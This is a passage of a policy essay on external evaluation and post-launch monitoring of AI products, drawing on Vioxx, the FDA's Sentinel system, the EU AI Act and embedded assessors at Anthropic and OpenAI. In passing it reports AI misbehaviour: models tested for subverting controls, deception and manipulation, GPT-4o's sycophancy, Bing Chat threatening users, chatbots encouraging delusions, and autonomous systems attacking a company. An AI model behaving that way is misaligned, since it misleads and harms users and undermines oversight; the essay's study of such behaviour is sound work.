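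METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered less in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

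METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check METR's opinion, however. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

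Anthropic's second arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, fits less well with its own standard. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has other sources of income, so it may not depend on Anthropic. But it sells businesses and governments help with adopting AI, the technology it will be judging, and a frightening report could hurt that business. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

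### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Each of its four assessors has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines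 to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the terms used for Wren, Goodfire would be doing evidence-based production labelled as assessment, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

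Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, it will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It gives its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

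In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee might well decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

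Some OpenAI employees were reportedly discussing sycophancy on Slack before the company released its GPT-4o update in April 2025. An assessor who saw only the formal record would have missed this warning, so access to Slack could have helped.

### The auditors of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each company also aims for an independent committee of its board to meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

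Desai's main complaint is that the Accord leaves open who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could review safety controls it had helped design. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both would probably win business under stricter rules, but the gap they describe is real, and each of the six companies could fill it differently.

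Existing evaluators may count towards the commitment. Anthropic mentions the Accord in announcing METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling it. It is less clear whether these evaluators are auditors. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

| | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
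|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's staff | Each company chooses its own |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none | Each company hires its own |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor | The company's safety controls |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | No common standard |
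| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | No deadline for finishing an audit |
| Termination | Anthropic can withdraw access | Short fixed terms, and OpenAI decides on any extra access | The commitment is voluntary |
| Checking | Outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence | A board committee sees Transluce's full findings | A board committee reviews the company's compliance |
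| Effects on users | No study announced | No study announced | No study required |

None of the three arrangements would meet the strict definition of independence, because in each the company chooses the evaluator and controls its access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, because it combines broad access with a right to publish and no fee. The Accord's auditors are the hardest to assess, because much depends on contracts that most of the companies have not yet signed.

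The last row of the table matters most for side effects. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, before public release. Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Transluce's work on manipulation is the closest to studying effects on users, but it will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulative behaviour, not what happens to people who are manipulated. These are reasonable priorities for people who fear that an AI system could escape human control, but they do not help answer the question about Wren.

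Earlier official thinking about AI audits was broader. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggested that auditors should check whether a system suits its actual use, whether anyone monitors it periodically, and whether its developer contributes to a database of adverse incidents.

Embedded evaluators could do some of this work without much change to their terms. With access to a sample of ChatGPT conversations, they could measure how often OpenAI's classifier for signs of psychosis is wrong. They could also check whether teenagers in crisis are now seeing more hotline numbers, as OpenAI says, or fewer, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found. They would still need data from outside the company to learn about former users and people who never used the product.

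### Ignorant outsiders and captured insiders

Critics of independent evaluation can argue that outsiders don't know enough about the product to judge it, and that anyone who gets close enough to learn will come to see things as the company does.

The first half of the argument is largely right. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it benefits if others accept the argument. But not knowing how a company's systems work has hampered studies of users too. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute received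 OpenAI's account of how parental alerts work only after the institute had run its tests.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises concerns about capture. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of such ties. He also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

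Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices by invitation. The evidence that METR has been captured is weaker. Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and revealed the extent of the redactions. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that the risk was low, and outsiders cannot see enough of the evidence to know whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed too.

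Pooled funding is the remedy with the best experimental support. Producers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. An annual levy of one cent per weekly user would raise about $9 million from ChatGPT, based on the 900 million users OpenAI reported in 2026. That would be enough to pay more than 110,000 participants $80 each, the maximum payment for giving up AI for two weeks in the deactivation trial. But a fund cannot help an evaluator if the company refuses access, and whoever controls the fund can also favour some evaluators over others.

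Rotating evaluators gives them less time to become friends with the producers they assess. After Enron, American law required the partner who leads a company's audit to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Rotating too often would waste what evaluators have learned, and a six-week pilot is too short for them to learn much. Rotation could also disrupt studies of side effects that follow a panel of users, since a new team should not have to abandon the panel halfway through the year. One solution would be to have a permanent body collect the data and rotate the teams that analyse it.

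Public bodies can run evaluations themselves. The British trial that varied a chatbot's warmth involved the government's AI Security Institute and needed no producer's permission. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) object in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that regulators rarely have the expertise to design such evaluations. Several of these researchers have a stake in that objection because they work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations, but governments do have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. A government may also want its national AI industry to do well, so a public evaluator needs the same protection against interference as a private one.

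Accreditation would provide the missing check on evaluators by having an outside body certify that they are competent and impartial. Desai wants it alongside minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. She concedes that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers. They could also shut out small university teams, leaving the work to large firms that also sell consulting.

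An accreditor also needs an agreed standard for good work. Cotra's doubts suggest that nobody has one yet for evaluating the risk of losing control of AI. Evaluators of side effects can borrow more from medicine and road safety. An accreditor could already ask whether a team tracked the people who dropped out, used a comparison group without the product, and let someone else recheck a random sample of its cases.

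## What can public authorities require once a product is in use?

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. A public authority can compel a producer to report harm, hand over records, change a warning or stop selling a product. Drug regulators have long used such powers after launch. In the United States, they gained some of the most important of these powers because of the painkiller Vioxx.

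### How Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

Merck launched Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 as a treatment for arthritis and acute pain that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. To show this, it ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the heart attack rates as 0.5 per cent on Vioxx and 0.1 per cent on naproxen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results in June 2000.

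VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. This hypothesis was reasonable, but it also favored Merck, which made Vioxx.

FDA staff wrote two reports on the heart risk in February 2001. Outside scientists urged the agency to ask for another safety trial, but according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA required only precautions on the label. These did not appear until April 2002, partly because the FDA could not then dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate it with Merck.

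Another Merck trial, APPROVe, settled the question, although it was designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. That is about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients, and naproxen could not explain them because the comparison group took a placebo instead. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

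Merck's own trials therefore supplied both the first strong warning and the proof. Outsiders could have got good evidence sooner from medical records. David Graham, an FDA scientist, found a higher heart risk in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group, but presented his results only a month before the withdrawal.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) worked out how early British family doctors' records could have revealed the cardiovascular risk of Vioxx (rofecoxib). They found 3,218 Vioxx users with a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In a *case-crossover* analysis, they checked whether each person was more likely to have been on Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This compares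 each patient with themselves, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or family history, cannot explain the result. With the first two years of records, the estimated risk was already almost four times as high on Vioxx as off it (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 8.3). A more conventional comparison with other Vioxx users needed three years of records to show a clear effect.

The early estimate is probably too high because doctors were prescribing more Vioxx every month, so patients were more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it was harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a Danish study with a different design that found a signal after 18 months. They also knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator searching records on hundreds of drugs would have had many false alarms. But VIGOR had already suggested a risk of heart attacks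 in 2000, so the FDA would have needed the records only to check that suspicion, and could have done so about three years before the withdrawal.

Voluntary reports were a poor substitute. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Voluntary reporting will have the same difficulty showing that a chatbot has made people lonely or worse at mathematics.

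### The law of 2007 and Sentinel

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. It let the FDA order a company to study a suspected harm after approval, and to change a label when new safety information appeared. It also required the agency to build a system for searching health records, which became Sentinel, and set a target of covering 100 million patients by July 2012.

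Insurers and health systems that take part in Sentinel keep their records on their own computers, in a common format. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether new users of one blood thinner bleed more often than new users of another. Its analysts write a program to answer this and send it to the partners, who run it on their own records and usually return only totals. The drug's maker does not hold the records, choose the question or do the analysis.

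After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A query in the pilot version of the FDA's Sentinel system found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of the older drug warfarin. Doctors had probably reported more cases because dabigatran was new. This quick answer was useful but incomplete. A later, more careful FDA study of elderly patients found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less in the brain.

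The 2007 Act also requires the FDA to find that public evidence, from reports and Sentinel, will not be enough to answer the question before it can order a company to run a study.

American drug safety now combines a duty to report, data that the producer does not control, analysts who work for the public, and the power to act on their findings. During the Vioxx dispute, the FDA had the reports and some analysts, but it had no large system of records to query and too little power to require label changes. Among AI products, driverless cars come fairly close to having all four elements, because the federal agency that requires crash reports can also investigate and seek a recall, while most other AI products are covered by fewer of them.

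### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The main monitoring duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, marking exams and credit scoring. Article 72 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider uses this data to judge whether its own system still complies with the Act.

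The European Commission's *Recital 155* says that monitoring should help providers improve their systems and correct faults in good time. This is evidence-based production, required by law. A maker of hiring software might learn from such monitoring that the software had become less accurate, but it need not find out what happened to the applicants the software rejected.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to tell the national authority about a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights, once the provider has established that its system probably played a part. It must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates, and must tell the authority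 before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

This procedure suits a single identifiable event, such as a machine injuring someone. It is much less suited to a harm like that of Vioxx, where each case looked like an ordinary heart attack and only a comparison of many patients revealed the excess. Similarly, if exam-marking software took two marks off every pupil who wrote in a second language, no single result would look like an incident.

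It is unclear whether these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI but did not change the dates for Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both articles as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so a company can argue that it has nothing to monitor until those rules apply.

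| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally begin to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed purposes such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin will generally be exempt from the Act's requirements unless their design changes significantly. Because producers often rework AI products, the exemption may not last long for many of them, though lawyers will dispute what "significantly" means. The Omnibus also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, which will be easier for companies but will make it harder for outsiders to compare results across companies.

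The Omnibus gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that will supervise many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data and appoint independent experts to help. It could use these powers to obtain evidence that no university team could get, but only to check compliance with the AI Act.

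An everyday chatbot like Wren would not normally be high-risk, because its company does not sell it for any of the listed purposes. Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but again the producer does the tracking. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may be more useful to outside researchers studying slow effects on ordinary users.

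### Medical devices and an AI that prescribes

AI that counts as a medical device faces older and stricter rules. By January 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 such devices (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to an FDA database. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and individual doctors and patients have none.

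The results show that a duty to report can achieve little by itself. Manufacturers file almost 97 per cent of all device reports, and nearly a third of reports arrive late, mostly by more than six months. Five devices accounted for 98 per cent of the reports about AI between 2010 and 2023, though it is unlikely that they caused nearly all the problems. Most of the AI reports described the problem only as a "malfunction".

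Price points out that these reports cover individual failures, not overall performance, and that a system's performance can decline even if its software stays the same. When the coronavirus pandemic filled hospitals with unfamiliar patients in 2020, software for predicting sepsis became much less accurate. Hospitals could monitor for such declines, but insurers rarely pay them to. Sentinel cannot easily monitor performance either, because an insurance claim shows which drug a pharmacist dispensed but usually not which software read a scan, let alone which version.

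The FDA partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but it still does the testing itself. For changes outside the plan, it usually has to show only that the new version is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Small differences can add up, so a later version may be quite unlike the one the FDA first examined.

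In Britain, manufacturers have had to follow stricter monitoring rules since June 2025, and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Doctors, patients and relatives can also report problems directly through the agency's Yellow Card scheme, so the MHRA can learn of a problem before the manufacturer reports it. The manufacturer still investigates.

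Utah is trying a more direct form of supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

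This is a sensible way to catch bad decisions early, and a human professional makes the judgement. But the physicians check what the AI prescribed, and a reasonable prescription can still harm a patient. Even if Nolla followed up all 500 patients and none had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 by the rule of three. The pilot would produce better evidence about side effects if somebody contacted the patients a few months later and compared them with similar patients who had seen a doctor.

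| Rules | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| American drugs since 2007 | Producers, doctors and patients send reports; insurers and health systems hold the records | The FDA, with its own analysts |
| High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | The provider, partly from its customers | The provider, then the authorities |
| AI medical devices in the US | Almost entirely the manufacturer | The manufacturer, then the FDA |
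| AI medical devices in Britain | The manufacturer, and anyone who files a Yellow Card | The manufacturer, then the MHRA |
| Utah's acne pilot | Nolla's service generates the prescriptions | Physicians, who review the decisions |

### The bills before Congress

Three major American proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law, would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the federal government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

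| Proposal | Distinctive provision | How far it reaches effects after launch |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Mostly acts before launch |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | People outside the company could seek damages for some harms |

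These provisions deal mainly with dangerous models, as does the voluntary White House Accord. They would help most if a model could cause a catastrophe, and much less if a popular chatbot slightly worsened the sleep of 50 million people. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering side effects, but a user drawn into a delusion by a chatbot may not count as a third party. Government evaluators inside a company could study its users if their mandate allowed it. None of the provisions in the table would create an equivalent of Sentinel.

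### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Britain could start with a much cheaper measure, collecting reports of AI side effects as the Yellow Card scheme does for medicines. That scheme began in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, and doctors originally posted their reports on yellow cards. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Echo Chamber of One* that recognising "AI psychosis" as a clinical entity could help regulators such as the MHRA log mental health harms linked to AI in a similar way. They also want psychiatrists to ask new patients about their use of technology.

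Extending the Yellow Card scheme to chatbots would let a public body collect reports that now go to companies, newspapers and support groups. If it accepted complaints of every kind, analysts could check whether one chatbot received an unusual share of reports about psychosis. A useful form would ask for the product, the dates and hours of use, and permission to keep the conversations. The dates would help investigators identify the version.

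Au Yeung and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Existing diagnoses may cover these patients, and the name "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has proved. A scheme limited to psychosis could miss other harms. These are good arguments against rushing to create a new diagnosis, but a reporting scheme does not need one, because a doctor can file a Yellow Card on a suspicion.

A larger obstacle is that the MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices, and most chatbots are neither. It could collect the reports and publish a warning, but Parliament would probably have to pass a law before anyone could make a chatbot company respond to them.

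### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Courts can force a company to reveal what it knew. In American lawsuits, a procedure called *discovery* lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This can produce emails, abandoned studies and test results that the company would not have published.

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes research that used court documents from the Vioxx lawsuits and found that Merck had played down safety results. A published paper on ADVANTAGE, a Vioxx trial, left out some participants' deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that "the initial paper was written at Merck" and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him, neither of which readers of the original article could have known.

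OpenAI now faces similar demands. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. More than a dozen private suits are also under way.

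The states could ask, for example, whether OpenAI measured signs of psychosis before and after its sycophantic update of April 2025, and what employees wrote about the update on Slack. They might also obtain users' conversations. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers were looking for copied articles, but a sample of that size could also show how often a chatbot flatters people or mishandles a crisis.

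Lawsuits are nevertheless a slow and haphazard way to learn about side effects. The main research on the Vioxx documents appeared in 2008, four years after the drug's withdrawal. Lawyers look for documents that help their side, and an alarming email from a worried employee doesn't show how many people were harmed. Courts often keep evidence confidential, and a case can settle before a trial makes the evidence public. States can avoid some of these problems by making publication a condition of settling, as they did in 1998 when they required tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents.

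### Where the drug comparison fails

A Vioxx tablet of a given strength was the same in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of records. Producers may change a chatbot every few weeks, so even two years of data, the minimum in the British analysis, would cover many versions. Regulators could require companies to record which version each user had, and could also study features that last longer than a version, such as memory across conversations.

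Chatbots also have no fixed dose and no prescriber. A doctor sets a patient's dose and can advise someone with a weak heart against taking a drug, but chatbot users decide for themselves each time how long to talk. The nearest comparison is with painkillers sold without a prescription, which the British records do not cover.

Companies' logs measure use more precisely than any prescription does, but they are hard to connect with what happens to people. An American insurer often pays for both a patient's pills and their hospital stay, so Sentinel's partners can find both in the same records. Nobody routinely holds records of both a person's chatbot use and their hospital admissions. A similar system for chatbots would have to match accounts to patients, which would intrude more on privacy and be impossible for people who use a chatbot without an account.

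Even with matched records, case-crossover analysis, the method that worked fastest for Vioxx, would miss many effects of AI, such as loneliness or the gradual loss of a skill, because they have no date. The method needs a dated event, such as a heart attack, and a person who sometimes uses the product and sometimes doesn't.

Many effects of AI are also social and reach people who don't use the product, whereas Vioxx harmed the people who took it. If half a class uses a chatbot for homework, the teacher may change the homework for everybody, including pupils who never used the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users in that class would miss the change.

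In some respects, though, AI products are easier to regulate after launch than drugs. Merck had to get its tablets back from pharmacies and patients, whereas OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. A regulator could also require an AI company to release a major new feature in randomly chosen regions first, which isn't possible with a drug already in every pharmacy and would create a comparison group at little cost.

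The comparison with drugs works best for products with a narrow purpose. Nolla's acne patients have a known condition, a specific treatment and usually a medical record, so an evaluator could follow them much as drug researchers would. Wren's users have none of these in common, and its company could not say what condition it is supposed to treat.

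## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Suppose evaluators follow Wren's users for a year and take another year to analyse and publish the results. If they find harm, the company can reply that it has long since replaced the version they studied. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that science now lags so far behind the products that companies can use the delay as a defence.

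### Why the evidence arrives late

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest named "the negative effects of online content" as one of the causes, while scientists were still debating whether such technology harms people. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, technology companies delayed for years before giving the court data about her last months.

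According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and data. Those scientists can't produce good causal evidence in time, which makes it harder for governments to regulate, so companies have even less reason to pay for safety research. Some executives have allegedly refused both to fund such research without causal evidence and to fund the work needed to produce that evidence.

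Matias says that products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so a study can be out of date before it is finished. The Turkish mathematics experiment ran in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025, by which time newer models had replaced the one it used. Consumer Reports points out that when everybody gets a slightly different product, laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms to small groups.

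Research on AI's effects is also new. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) draws on more than a decade of long-term and experimental research on screens and smartphones, but found that most AI studies measured people only once or lasted a single session. The reviewers deliberately searched for harm, so their review is a better guide to what researchers have studied than to the balance of good and bad effects. An article on chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls its evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had monitored those harms systematically.

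"We have changed it since" is a good answer to a study of one version's quirks, but a much weaker one if the harm came from a feature the company kept, such as giving pupils complete solutions. An evaluator can also study a year of access to Wren, including updates, since that is what users experience. The result would describe that year accurately, and would apply to the next year to the extent that the product stayed similar. If the company believes an update removed the harm, it can show its evidence.

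### Minimum viable evidence

Researchers often have to prove that a technology causes harm before they are allowed to test a remedy. Orben and Matias want them to investigate the harm and test remedies at the same time. Under their proposal, which they call *minimum viable evidence*, policymakers and researchers would agree on how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy, and could set that threshold well below proof. Panels would choose the threshold, and could consist of affected people, members of the public, or experts who make rapid assessments in "science courts".

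The threshold would be lower for a company that obstructs or fails to support independent research and keeps its own safety testing secret. Suppose psychiatrists report that some patients became psychotic after very long conversations with Wren. A panel might normally ask for these reports and a controlled study before it tried a compulsory break after two hours. If Wren's company refused to release its figures on long sessions, the reports alone could be enough. The panel would still only be testing breaks, which is a much smaller step than imposing them on everyone permanently.

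This would reverse companies' incentive to keep the public uninformed, because they would lose by it instead of gaining. A company's silence is still only weak evidence of harm. Companies with reassuring figures have good reason to publish them, but a small company may have no figures, or a cautious lawyer, so a panel would have to distinguish between refusing to share data and never having collected any. The panel would also need some legal power to make companies take part in tests, because without it researchers could test only remedies they can apply themselves, such as a browser extension that limits use.

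Orben and Matias propose public registries, like those for reporting polluted waterways, to find suspected harms sooner. Officials could also note AI involvement in existing records, such as those of deaths or domestic violence. Death records would be less distorted by publicity than collections of news stories, though someone would still have to check the dead person's phone to see whether AI was involved.

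Consumer Reports is interested in a "Bad if true" list, which would record possible harms before anyone has confirmed them, so that researchers and companies know where to look first. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. In its own work, Consumer Reports faces accusations of overreacting when it warns early, but the harm continues while it waits for scientists to agree.

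### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can prevent people from ever getting it. The paper distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label, which supplies some of the missing information.

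Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. One of these would require companies to monitor the uses and effects of their systems after release and report periodically. When the researchers compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States in February 2025, they credited only the EU with such a rule.

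They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study easily measured problems, such as openly prejudiced answers, more than subtle effects on society. And a good record can be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if 28 per cent of launches ended in disaster.

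Demanding more proof can delay action or prevent harm, depending on who must supply the proof and whether the product can be sold in the meantime. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because in the early 1960s an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market by demanding better proof that it was safe. The manufacturer had to supply that proof before it could sell the drug.

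Casper and colleagues' main academic opponents are Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues considered the group's four proposed milestones too vague to guide anyone, and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

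Bommasani and colleagues have since set out a fuller position and listed many of their ties to companies. They want policy to rest on credible evidence that policymakers can act on, and they acknowledge that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used uncertainty to prevent action. They also want policy to generate evidence by making large AI companies disclose more, monitoring effects after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which measures. People who disagree about whether a harm is real might still agree on what to do if a study finds it.

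The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, and differ mainly about costly restrictions and how much harm process rules can do. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". In response to fears of a slippery slope, they argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But paperwork can also be uninformative, as American reports on AI medical devices often are, and it burdens small developers more than large ones.

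### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues quote several people who are more sceptical of early action. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, insisted on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate them. That objection is weaker for side effects, because drug regulators have seen over decades which early warnings turned out to be right.

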